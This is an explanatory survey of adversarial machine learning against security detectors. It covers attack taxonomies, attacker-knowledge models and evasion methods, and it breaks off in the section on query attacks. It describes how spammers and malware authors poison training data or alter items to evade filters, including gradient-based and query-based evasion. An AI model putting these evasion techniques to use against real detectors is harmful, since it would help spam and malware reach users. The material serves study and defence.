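# Attacks on machine learning in spam, malware and intrusion detection: a taxonomy and its white-box and black-box threat models

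## How a security detector learns to tell harmful from harmless

Spam filters, antivirus programs and intrusion detection systems sort emails, files and network traffic into harmful and benign. Specialists used to write most of the rules for this by hand. Machine learning now does much of this work, with a program deriving its own rules from examples. This gives spammers, malware writers and intruders new ways to attack. They can study the finished detector, test items against it and sometimes supply part of the data it learns from. Researchers call the study of these attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning. Published attacks on statistical spam filters go back at least to 2004.

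A detector, in this field, is a classifier: it takes an item and assigns it one of two labels, harmful or benign.

### Training and deployment

In training, developers collect examples whose labels they know, and a learning algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those labels with few mistakes. In deployment, the rule labels new items. The two phases can alternate while the detector is in use. Gmail's filters keep learning from users who mark a message as spam or ask for a sender's mail to go to their inbox, as Kumaran explained in *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters* (2022).

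An email or program must be converted into features, which are numbers that measure its properties, before the algorithm can use it. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) lists several ways to get features from an email, including noting whether each word is present, comparing how often it occurs with its frequency in ordinary language, and counting short runs of characters. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of 3.2 million malicious and benign files, describes each Windows program by 2,568 numbers, such as its size, the entries in its headers, counts of telltale strings and details of its digital certificate.

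For the search itself, Barreno and colleagues give a common formula:

f* = argmin [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f) ]

Here x is the features of one training example, y is its true label (1 for harmful, 0 for benign) and f is a candidate rule. The loss ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and it is summed over all the training examples. The term ρ(f) measures how complicated the rule is, and λ sets how much that counts. Without this second term, the algorithm could pick a rule that memorises its examples and does badly on new ones.

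The labels a detector learns from are rarely certain, and they may come largely from older detectors. Joyce and colleagues, for example, labeled files using the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a public scanning service. They counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as benign if none did after a second scan at least 30 days later.

### A toy spam filter

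A simplified spam filter might use five features, each of which is 1 if a particular word occurs in an email and 0 if it doesn't. Each word has a weight: prize +1.5, click +1.0, meeting −1.6, invoice −1.1, thanks −0.4. The filter adds the weights of the words present and blocks any message that scores above 0.

| Words present | Sum | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize, click | 1.5 + 1.0 | 2.5 | block |
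| meeting, thanks | −1.6 − 0.4 | −2.0 | deliver |
| click, thanks | 1.0 − 0.4 | 0.6 | block |
| invoice, click | −1.1 + 1.0 | −0.1 | deliver |

These weights are invented, but a simple algorithm could learn similar ones. It starts every weight at zero and goes through the labelled emails one at a time. If the current weights let a spam message through, the algorithm slightly raises the weights of the words in that message. If they block a wanted message, it slightly lowers the weights of the words in that one. After enough rounds, words typical of spam tend to have positive weights and words typical of ordinary correspondence negative ones. The basic classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained is far larger, since it combines hundreds of small decision trees, but it also produces a score to compare with a threshold.

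The filter represents the "prize, click" email as the list (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and it represents every other email that contains only those two of the five words the same way, whatever else the email contains. All such lists of numbers make up the feature space. The real emails, files and packets make up the problem space, and they must still work after any alteration. Computing an item's features is routine, but Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that, for software, there is typically no direct way to turn a chosen list of numbers back into a working program.

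### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a harmless item that the detector blocks, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. The toy filter makes both errors even when nobody is attacking it. A colleague's message that says "thanks, click here for the minutes" scores 0.6, so the filter blocks it. A fake bill with a payment link, containing only "invoice" and "click" from the list, scores −0.1 and reaches the inbox.

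Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With the threshold at 1 instead of 0, the colleague's message arrives, but so does any spam that scores between 0 and 1. With the threshold at −0.5, the filter stops the fake bill, but also every genuine bill that has the same two words. No threshold can separate the fake bill from the genuine ones, because their features are identical. The developer would have to add a feature on which they differ.

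In malware and intrusion detection, the threshold usually has to be strict because nearly everything the detector examines is benign. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign items. If there is one attack for every 100 benign items, the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

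Real networks can be much more lopsided than that. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published in 2000, imagined a small site whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 records in the million are hostile. Suppose a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one benign record in 100,000. It then raises about 10 false alarms, and two thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags one benign record in 1,000, which still sounds respectable, about 1,000 false alarms bury the 20 real ones, and only 2% of alarms mean anything. The general form is Bayes' theorem, with I for an intrusion and A for an alarm:

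P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [ P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I) ]

P(not I) is so close to 1 that the false positive rate, P(A | not I), largely determines the share of alarms that are real. Catching more intrusions helps little. With one false alarm per 100,000 benign records, 58% of alarms are real if the detector finds 70% of the hostile records, and 67% are real if it finds all of them. Axelsson worried that operators would learn to ignore a detector that is usually wrong.

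His site was hypothetical, but Yang, Chen and colleagues studied a real one in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* They analysed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's staff faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of alerts were related to a successful attack. Not all the rest were false positives. At least 27% were real attempts that failed, and 49% were benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. The centre runs an unusually open network, so its numbers may not apply to a bank.

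A detector set to raise fewer false alarms also catches less malware. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the first EMBER model, from 2018, caught over 98.2% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, and over 92.99% at 0.1%. By those figures, the stricter setting misses almost four times as much malware. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%. Their basic, untuned classifier detects 94.48% of malware at 1%.

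Spam is a partial exception because it is common. Google once said that it made up 50 to 70% of the messages Gmail receives, according to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*. A spam filter's threshold is still strict because losing a job offer does more harm than receiving one more advertisement. In 2015 Google said that its filter wrongly caught about 0.05% of wanted mail, according to eWeek's *Google Taps Neural Network Tech to Bolster Anti-Spam Efforts*.

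### Classifiers, signatures and anomaly detectors

The toy filter is a learned classifier. It is trained on both harmful and benign examples, and it weighs many features against each other. Security products also use two other designs, which fail in different ways.

A signature is a pattern that corresponds to a known threat, and the detector raises an alarm when an item matches it. The 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of an email attachment with the filename "freepics.exe". The check is quick, and an analyst can see why it raised an alarm. But if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", the signature no longer matches. This is a serious weakness when harmful items change constantly, and Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from day to day. Analysts often derive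 signatures by taking malware apart, though some systems learn them automatically from examples.

An anomaly detector builds a profile of normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so it needs no examples of attacks. In NIST's example, web traffic normally takes up 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours, and the detector alerts an administrator when the share rises well above that. This method can catch new attacks, but it also produces many false positives because harmless behaviour can also be unusual. NIST gives the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run while the detector was building its profile, it looks like an intrusion the first time it does. The detector can also miss an intruder who was already active during that period, because it learned to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

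Products usually combine designs. Antivirus companies keep the details secret, but *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a typical arrangement from public information. The product first checks each file against signatures, which takes hundredths of a second, and against an allowlist of known benign files, which is meant to prevent false alarms. Files that match neither go to a classifier that examines them without running them, in a fraction of a second. It passes files that score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one and sends the rest to a second classifier, which judges what the program does when it runs in an isolated environment. This last stage often takes several seconds. The order saves computing time, but a harmful file that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the last stage.

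### The same-distribution assumption

Training minimises errors on old examples, but the defender cares about errors on new ones. A low error rate in training is good evidence of a low error rate in service if the training set is large enough and future data come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning that the same kinds of item turn up with the same frequencies. Barreno and colleagues call this second condition the stationarity assumption.

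A detector can learn the wrong distinction even when nobody is attacking it. Arp and colleagues assembled a dataset of Android apps, with benign apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app markets. A standard type of classifier found 96.4% of the malware. When they took both kinds from Google's store, the figure dropped to 84.6%. One of the five features that pointed most strongly to a benign app was the address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to identify which store an app came from.

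A detector's weights can also become outdated. The toy filter's weight of −1.1 for "invoice" reflects a period when the word appeared mostly in honest mail, and if fake bills become common, the weight will have the wrong sign. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) measures drift in malware data by checking whether features that indicated malware in the training set still do so in files from the next month or quarter. Gradual change does not always reduce accuracy much. When Joyce and colleagues trained on 52 weeks of files and tested on the following 12, accuracy held up well, though less so for malware families that were absent from the training data.

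An adversary is a harder problem than drift, because he picks his items in response to the detector. A test result of 99% describes the average item of the past. The attacker has no interest in the average. If he finds one kind of harmful item that falls in the remaining 1%, he can send nothing else, and the detection rate for his campaign may be close to zero while the detector itself has not changed at all. Feedback makes the search easier, and *Trident*, a malware detection study, cites earlier research which found that *Trident* (2026)

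's adversaries, the people who write malware, often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools.

Joyce and colleagues give some idea of the effect with 6,315 malicious files, set aside because every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed them at first. In the ordinary test set, the classifier scored a randomly chosen malicious file higher than a randomly chosen benign one 99.7% of the time. For the set-aside files, the figure was 95.4%. They think even this overstates the classifier's performance, because benign files heavily outnumber malicious ones in this test. Nobody built these files to evade this particular classifier, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it would perform against files built for that purpose.

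The usual remedy is to retrain on fresh examples. Experts have to label them, which is slow and expensive, though a provider can avoid much of that expense by learning from its users' reports instead. Either way, some of the fresh examples come from the attacker. A spammer who cannot change the filter directly can still send email to the people whose mail it learns from, so he may influence the filter's next weights as well as the messages it will classify.

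## The taxonomy: influence, security violation and specificity

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed three axes for sorting attacks on learning systems, using an intrusion detector as their running example. They used "attack" only for attacks on the detector and "intrusion" for breaking into the computers behind it. In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues took most of their examples from spam, surveyed the attacks then in the literature and described attacks as a game with explicit moves and costs.

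### Three axes and eight classes

The first axis is influence. In a causative attack, also known as poisoning, the attacker controls some of the training data and so changes what the detector learns. In an exploratory attack, the attacker does not alter training but sends items to the trained detector and may observe its verdicts. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, considered causative attacks the more fundamental kind of attack on learning. Only systems that learn from data are open to them, whereas deliberately altered input can make many kinds of software perform badly.

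The second axis is the security violation. A detector should keep attackers away from what it protects without disrupting normal use. An integrity attack gets harmful items past the detector as false negatives, which is what a virus author wants. An availability attack disrupts normal use by denying service, usually through false positives. For example, a dishonest merchant might want a detector to block traffic to a competitor's web shop.

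Specificity, the third axis, measures how narrow the attacker's aim is. It ranges from targeted attacks, which concern one particular item, to indiscriminate attacks, which concern a broad class of items. An attack on all the mail from one company falls in between.

The taxonomy has three axes with two options each, which gives eight classes of attack. Barreno and colleagues illustrated them with four scenarios, each in a targeted and an indiscriminate variant.

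In the causative integrity scenario, a spammer influences the filter's training before he sends his campaign. He plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", so he first sends harmless messages made of the same words, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that uses only the presence of words cannot tell the two apart. If it learns to classify the harmless version as good mail, it may later pass the pitch. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain before the pitch arrives, or if the pitch contains words that are very strong signs of spam.

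In the causative availability scenario, the attacker sends spam that also contains many ordinary words. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail.

In the exploratory integrity scenario, a spammer rewords his message until the filter passes it. But a heavily disguised advertisement sells less, and sending many trial messages may attract attention.

In the exploratory availability scenario, the attacker sends a huge spam campaign with the victim's address as the sender. Bounce messages, out-of-office replies and angry complaints then bury the victim's real mail.

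| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative integrity | Teach the filter to pass one planned spam message | Teach it to pass any one of many variants |
| Causative availability | Teach it to block one particular wanted message | Teach it to block much of the wanted mail |
| Exploratory integrity | Disguise one chosen spam message | Try disguises on many messages and use whichever gets through |
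| Exploratory availability | Flood one chosen inbox | Flood any of several inboxes, for example across an organisation |

### The game between attacker and defender

Barreno and colleagues also wrote the taxonomy as a game. The exploratory version runs as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E for producing test items.
3. Training data X arrive from a source that the attacker does not control, and the defender computes the detector f = H(X).
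4. The attacker applies A_E to X and f, which determines the distribution of the test items E.
5. The players add up the cost over all the test items:

total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over every (x, y) in E

Here x is an item, f(x) is the detector's verdict and y is the true label. C is the cost to the defender of giving that verdict to that item. For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues usually assume that the attacker gains about as much as the defender loses.

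The attacker commits to A_E before training but carries it out afterwards, and it may include querying the trained detector. How much of X and f he can see depends on the setting, and none of the three axes covers his knowledge.

In the causative game, the attacker chooses a second procedure, A_T, at step 2, and the training data come from it, so the detector f depends partly on the attacker's choices. The influence axis therefore sets the structure of the game and the order of moves, since the attacker may act only after training or before it as well. The security violation and specificity axes set the cost C. In an integrity attack C is high for false negatives, and in an availability attack it is high for false positives. A targeted attack concentrates the high costs on a few items, while an indiscriminate one spreads them over many.

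If a spammer adds "meeting" (−1.6) and "invoice" (−1.1) to his "prize, click" message, its score in the toy filter drops from 2.5 to −0.2. This is below the threshold of 0, so the filter delivers the message. The spammer has changed E but not f. The delivered message is a false negative, which adds 1 to the defender's loss.

Suppose instead that the attacker gets the filter to train on spam containing the word "meeting", which raises the word's weight from −1.6 to −0.9. The score of a colleague's email containing "meeting" and "click" then rises from −0.6 to 0.1, so the filter blocks it, although the attacker never touched that email. The defender's loss is 1 if C counts false positives and 0 if it counts only false negatives.

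The game can also repeat, which better models a detector that retrains. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues analysed a simple case, a causative, targeted integrity attack on an anomaly detector. The detector accepts every point inside a sphere of fixed radius as normal, and it retrains by moving the sphere's centre to the mean of all the points it has accepted so far. The attacker wants it to accept a particular point outside the sphere, so in each round he places points at the edge nearest that target to pull the centre towards it.

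Let D be the distance the sphere has to move, measured in radii, and let N be the number of ordinary points the detector starts with. If only the attacker's points arrive after that, the number M that he needs is at least:

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

If the training data contains 1,000 ordinary points, the attacker must add about 1,700 to move the sphere by one radius, 6,400 for two and 19,000 for three. The number grows this fast because the detector never discards old data, so each point he adds makes the mean harder to move. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that keeping old data also makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the data.

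### Spam, virus and intrusion attacks in the same cells

The 2010 survey is a first test of whether the scheme works outside spam. The table below groups the survey's entries by field and adds one intrusion attack that Huang and colleagues described in 2011. SpamBayes is a spam filter. Polygraph and Autograph automatically derive signatures for viruses and worms. Stide is an anomaly detector that monitors the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system.

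| | Spam | Viruses and worms | Intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative integrity | – | Planting irrelevant features in the samples Polygraph learns from, then leaving them out (both) | Added in 2011: extra traffic that distorts a network anomaly detector's picture of normal (targeted) |
| Causative availability | Training SpamBayes to block one message (targeted) or most wanted mail (indiscriminate) | Getting Polygraph or Autograph to learn signatures that match harmless traffic (both) | – |
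| Exploratory integrity | Adding innocent words to spam (both); reverse engineering a classifier (targeted) | – | Imitating normal request sequences to get past stide (targeted); making hostile traffic statistically resemble normal traffic (indiscriminate) |
| Exploratory availability | – | – | Ordinary denial-of-service floods, not aimed at a learning component (both) |

"Both" means the attack has targeted and indiscriminate forms, and a dash means the survey has no entry. The division between the last two columns is not strict, because worms spread over networks and an intrusion detector may catch them.

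Every field has at least one entry, but none has an entry for every type of attack, and some of these gaps have practical causes. A causative integrity attack on a spam filter works only if the filter learns to treat the attacker's messages as good mail. Huang and colleagues thought it would be hard to trick people into labelling spam as wanted mail, and easier to get them to mark a strange, spam-like message as spam. They therefore concentrated on availability attacks against SpamBayes, which individuals and small organisations used for their own mail. They noted that webmail is different because some users may maliciously mislabel messages. The network anomaly detector they studied learned from unlabelled traffic, so an attacker did not need to trick anyone into mislabelling data, and both integrity and availability attacks were possible in principle.

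That network attack is an integrity attack on the detector because the attacker first sends extra traffic to make the detector accept a later flood as normal, which is a false negative. It is easy to misclassify because his final aim is to flood a network, which is a denial of service.

One theoretical result in the survey applies to all the causative classes. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that an attacker with complete control over a fraction β of the training examples can, in general, prevent a learner from reliably getting its error rate down to ε if

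β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error rate of 1%, an attacker who controls slightly less than 1% of the training data can prevent the learner from reaching the target. This is a worst case over learning problems, so it doesn't mean that every filter fails at that level. It shows why the share of the data that the attacker controls is such an important assumption in a causative attack.

### Why exploratory availability is nearly empty

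Barreno and colleagues could cite many ordinary denial-of-service attacks as examples of exploratory availability attacks, but these work even against systems that don't use learning. Exploratory availability attacks on the learning component were uncommon. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service and has no influence over training has better options.

Another reason, which the game suggests, is that a false positive requires a benign item, and benign items mostly come from other people. Without influence over training, the attacker cannot change a colleague's email or the weights the filter applies to it.

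The scenarios for this class avoid the problem by causing harm without a classification mistake. When replies flood the victim's inbox, the filter is right to deliver them because they aren't spam. In 2008, Barreno gave a different version for networks, in which the attacker sends intrusions that seem to come from an innocent machine. The detector recognises the intrusions correctly, but it then blocks the innocent machine because its policy is to block the apparent sender.

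A third scenario exploits computing time. Some spam filters analyse images, which can take much longer than analysing text, so an attacker could delay or even block other people's mail by sending many emails with pictures. Every verdict may be correct but late. The cost C(x, f(x), y) depends only on the item, the verdict and the true label, so the delay does not affect the cost in the basic game.

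Ponte and colleagues found that better-informed attackers made an experimental malware detection pipeline less responsive as well as easier to evade.

### How the terms shifted

Researchers have defined availability in several ways. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues meant an attack that causes so many false positives and false negatives that the detector becomes practically unusable. In 2010 they meant denial of service, usually through false positives. Huang and colleagues included both kinds of error in their list of definitions, but a few paragraphs later they described an availability violation as the filtering of benign items. An attack that makes a detector miss almost everything leaves it useless but may cause no false positives, so whether it violates availability depends on the definition.

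Huang and colleagues also added a third violation, privacy, which raised the number of classes from eight to twelve. In a privacy violation, the attacker uses the detector's outputs to infer confidential information, for example about the emails it was trained on. *A Framework for Secure Learning* (2019), a book chapter that builds on the earlier papers, keeps the basic scheme of three properties and a game between attacker and defender.

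NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies attacks on predictive systems, which include detectors, by the stage of learning and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. An availability breakdown disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access" to the system's services. An integrity violation makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce the predictions the attacker wants.

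They list six capabilities:

- control over training data
- control over the model's parameters
- control over test items
- control over source code
- the ability to submit queries
- "label limit", which is really a restriction, since it means that the attacker cannot choose the labels of his training examples

The influence axis leaves out some attacker capabilities and combines others. An attacker who alters the model's parameters or source code changes the detector without touching its training data, so he does not fit the 2010 definition of a causative attack. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the detector to react to a hidden mark and later puts that mark on his own items, so he needs control over both training data and test items. The causative game allows for this, since the attacker chooses both A_T and A_E, but the label "causative" does not indicate that he needs both.

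NIST's scheme has no separate axis for specificity. For poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack's goal by how broad the damage is. Poisoning that degrades the detector's performance overall is an availability attack, and poisoning that changes its classification of a few chosen items is an integrity attack. Several attacks therefore fall into a different category than they do in the three-axis taxonomy.

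| Attack | 2010 taxonomy | NIST's 2025 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Train a spam filter to block most wanted mail | Causative availability | Availability |
| Train a spam filter to block one particular wanted message | Causative availability | Integrity |
| Train an industrial detector to miss real attacks | Causative integrity | Availability |
| Add innocent words to spam | Exploratory integrity | Integrity |
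| Slow a detector with items that are costly to process | Exploratory availability | Availability |
| Work out a detector's internals from its answers | Exploratory, usually as a step towards an integrity attack | Privacy |

Vassilev and colleagues place the first and third attacks under availability. The third targets detectors that protect industrial plants and often retrain on data from normal operation. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is learning, so that the detector later misses the real attack. Under the 2010 definitions, this is an integrity attack because it produces false negatives. Applying NIST's rule about a few chosen items would move the second attack from availability to integrity.

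Vassilev and colleagues use the term "energy-latency attacks" for attacks on speed, which require only the ability to submit queries. The published examples they cite are against neural networks for images and language, not security detectors. These attacks still belong in the exploratory availability cell, which the 2010 survey found nearly empty, because they need no influence over training and make a system slow or expensive to run.

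"Targeted" also has a second, newer meaning. In NIST's discussion of evasion, an attack is targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong label the item receives. That choice matters for an image classifier with a thousand labels, but a spam or malware detector with two labels has only one wrong answer for each item, so the older meaning is the useful one there.

One practical reason to group poisoning attacks by breadth is that broad attacks are usually easier to detect. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance figures, because it makes the detector much worse overall, whereas targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. A filter that has learned to block one particular legitimate email, or to pass one particular scam, may still perform well in testing. But this grouping no longer separates false positives, which lose users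 legitimate messages, from false negatives, which let fraudulent ones through.

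## White-box, gray-box and black-box: what the attacker knows

The spammer added "meeting" and "invoice" to get his "prize, click" message past the toy filter. He had to know something about the filter to choose these words, since "thanks" looks just as innocent but lowers the score much less. His attack is in the exploratory integrity class of the 2010 taxonomy whether he read the weights from a stolen copy of the filter or guessed well. Later researchers made the attacker's knowledge a separate dimension. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector fully. In a black-box attack, he knows nothing of its internals, and in a gray-box attack, he knows part of how it works.

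### What the 2010 game assumes

In the game that Barreno and colleagues describe, the attacker uses a procedure, A_E, to produce test items. His knowledge is the information about the training data X and the detector f that is available to A_E. At best he knows both completely, but he may know only part of the training data, or only the family of rules that f belongs to, for example that it adds up word weights. An attacker who knows enough about the data and the algorithm may not need to query the detector.

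Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and, in many cases, something about the training set, such as its distribution. An attacker who can eavesdrop on a network while an intrusion detector collects its training data could know the whole set. They consider this the most accurate assumption for most cases, and if it is wrong they would rather overestimate the attacker than underestimate him.

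### Four components of knowledge

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, describe the attacker's knowledge with four components:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X is the set of features, f is the learning algorithm together with the quantity it minimises, and w is the trained parameters, such as the toy filter's five weights. (In the 2010 game, X meant the training data and f meant the finished detector.) If the attacker lacks one of these components, he uses a substitute, called a surrogate. Biggio and Roli distinguish four standard settings.

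| Setting | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | known | known | known | known |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (gray-box) | surrogate | known | known | estimated |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (gray-box) | surrogate | known | surrogate | estimated |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | surrogate | partly known | surrogate | estimated |

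A spammer with surrogate data might collect his own spam and ordinary mail and train the same kind of filter on it. His weights will resemble the real ones if his mail resembles the real filter's training mail. A spammer with a surrogate learner doesn't know the real algorithm and picks one himself. Biggio and Roli also use this setting for an attacker who knows the algorithm but finds it too hard to calculate an attack against it. Detectors made of decision trees are an example, because their scores change in jumps, so he has no slope to follow.

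They object to reading "zero knowledge" literally. The attacker knows what the detector is for, so he has a rough idea of the data it was trained on. He also needs to know which changes could affect its features. If a malware detector monitors what a program does when it runs, adding any amount of code that never runs will leave the verdict unchanged and teach the attacker nothing. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) says more bluntly that an attack would be impossible without at least approximate knowledge of the features or of useful changes to the input.

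### One label, several definitions

Some definitions of a white-box attacker include a spammer who has a working copy of a filter, with all its features and weights, but has never seen the mail it was trained on, while other definitions exclude him.

The 2013 paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect knowledge as knowing the features, the type of classifier and the trained model. A spammer who knows all three but lacks the training data meets this definition but not Biggio and Roli's, which also requires the training data. *SoK*, a 2018 survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, requires much less and calls an attack white-box if the attacker has "some information about the model or its original training data".

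Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack in two ways in the same NIST document. Under their general definition, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. They classify an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data as gray-box. In their discussion of evasion, however, a white-box attacker needs to know only the model's architecture and parameters.

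| Definition | The spammer with a copy of the filter but no training data |
|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Perfect knowledge |
| Biggio and Roli | Limited knowledge |
| Papernot and colleagues | White-box |
| Vassilev and colleagues, general | Gray-box |
| Vassilev and colleagues, evasion | White-box |

The disagreement hardly matters for evasion. Once the spammer has the weights, he can calculate the score of any message, so the old mail wouldn't help him predict the verdict any better. The disagreement matters much more for poisoning, where he wants to predict how the filter will change when it retrains on a mixture of his messages and other people's.

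Papers also define the other labels differently. *Wild Patterns* uses "surrogate learner" for an attacker who has neither the training data nor the algorithm. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) uses it for an attacker who lacks only the algorithm and has the real training data, perhaps because it is public.

"Zero knowledge" can even mean nearly the opposite of black-box. In *Gradient Similarity* (2018), a zero-knowledge attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters and is unaware only of the added defence. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) uses the term in a similar way. A claim that a detector withstands "zero-knowledge attacks" therefore means little without a description of what the attacker knew.

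### The FAIL model

A commercial malware detector may not fit any of the standard settings. In *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) describe one that might have a publicly known architecture, private training data and a mix of known and secret features. For instance, the attacker may know that the detector looks at a program's system calls, but not that it also uses a reputation score. They point out that security companies often keep their features secret rather than their algorithms, while research on black-box attacks had mostly varied the algorithm.

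Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- **Features:** which features he can read
- **Algorithm:** which learning algorithm he uses to prepare the attack
- **Instances:** which labelled training examples he has
- **Leverage:** which features he can change

Each dimension is a matter of degree. An attacker might know 60% of the features and have a tenth of the training data, and a study should report both figures. Suciu and colleagues also use the model to check whether published studies state and test the attacker's limits on each dimension. They found that many studies leave a dimension out and so make an unstated assumption.

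The toy filter shows why features and leverage are separate. Suppose it also adds 0.5 to the score of any message from an unfamiliar sender. A spammer who doesn't know this calculates −0.2 for his message with "meeting" and "invoice" and expects it to arrive. The real score is 0.3, so the filter blocks it. If he learns about the feature, he still can't become a familiar sender, but he can add "thanks" to lower the score to −0.1.

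### Access and capability

An attacker's knowledge of a detector is different from his access to it, meaning what he can submit and what he gets back. Someone who has read a technical description of a company's intrusion detector may know its features and algorithm but have no way to send it anything. With a webmail account, an attacker can repeatedly test the provider's spam filter by sending himself messages, even if he doesn't know its weights.

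Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. An attacker with no access has to work from what he already knows. One who can see only whether a message lands in the inbox or the spam folder gets labels. If the filter also writes a numerical score into the message's header, he gets scores, which are far more informative. Vassilev and colleagues also separate query access from knowledge, although their definition of a black-box attacker mentions that he might have query access. Papernot and colleagues use separate columns for knowledge of the model, access to its inputs and outputs, and access to its training data when they sort published attacks.

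Capability covers what the attacker can alter. Biggio and colleagues note that he cannot feasibly remove content from PDF malware, and that adding content may change several features at once. Such limits apply even when he has complete knowledge. Suciu and colleagues tested this with an attack on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The attack succeeded in 80% of attempts when the attacker knew everything and could change any pixel, but in 4% when they kept only his changes within 18% of the image.

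### Gradient attacks

An attacker who can calculate the detector's score can treat evasion as a minimisation problem. Biggio and colleagues write it as:

x* = argmin g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here x⁰ is the harmful item the attacker wants to disguise, and x is a candidate disguise. The detector's score is g, which is higher for more suspicious items, and d measures how far x is from x⁰. The limit d_max represents the effort he can put in or the damage his item can take. For spam, d might count the words he changes.

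An item evades detection even if its score is just under the threshold. Biggio and colleagues have the attacker push the score as low as he can, because the defender could stop a borderline item by adjusting the threshold slightly.

In the toy filter, the spammer wants to keep "prize" and "click", so he can only add words. If he can add one word, his best choice is "meeting", which lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.9, but the filter still blocks the message. If he can add two, he also adds "invoice", and the message passes with a score of −0.2. A third word lowers the score to −0.6. Biggio and Roli recommend testing detectors this way, raising d_max step by step and plotting how performance falls. Two detectors with equal accuracy on ordinary mail can differ greatly in how many changes they withstand.

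The spammer found his words by reading the filter's weights. Most modern detectors have no fixed weight for each feature, because a feature's effect depends on the rest of the item, so an attacker can use the gradient instead. The gradient of g at a point x, written ∇g(x), is a list with one number per feature, and each number gives the rate at which the score changes as that feature increases. For the toy filter, the gradient is the list of weights, (1.5, 1.0, −1.6, −1.1, −0.4), and it is the same for every email.

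Now suppose the designer decides that an invoice in an email about a prize is suspicious, and adds 1.3 to the score whenever both words occur. The gradient's entry for "invoice" becomes

∂g/∂(invoice) = −1.1 + 1.3 × prize

Adding "invoice" still lowers the score by 1.1 in an email without "prize", but in the spammer's email it now raises the score by 0.2. No single ranking of good words works for every message, but the spammer can use the gradient at his own message to find which words help there.

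For a detector with smoothly varying features, the attacker repeats one small step:

x ← x − t · ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

The attacker moves the sample a distance t in the direction that lowers the score fastest, then recalculates the gradient at the new point. If the sample is more than d_max from the original, he moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. He stops when the score no longer falls appreciably.

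This can go wrong. The path may end in a dip where every small step raises the score but the item is still above the threshold. It may also lead to a region where the training data had no examples, so the score there is unreliable, especially if the attacker is using a surrogate. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards resemblance to benign items:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

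The sum runs over the n benign items xᵢ that the attacker has. The function k is large when x is close to one of them, h sets how close x must be, and λ sets how much weight this resemblance gets. The attacker may have to make more changes to reach the same score, but he is more likely to end up with an item that the detector actually treats as benign.

Words are also difficult to alter in small steps, because an email either contains "meeting" or does not, and cannot contain a fraction of it. The attacker has to choose nearby feature values that a real item could have.

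### Query attacks

An attacker who can't calculate the gradient may be able to estimate it. If the detector returns scores, he can change one feature slightly in each direction and compare:

∂g/∂xᵢ ≈ [g(x + heᵢ) − g(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

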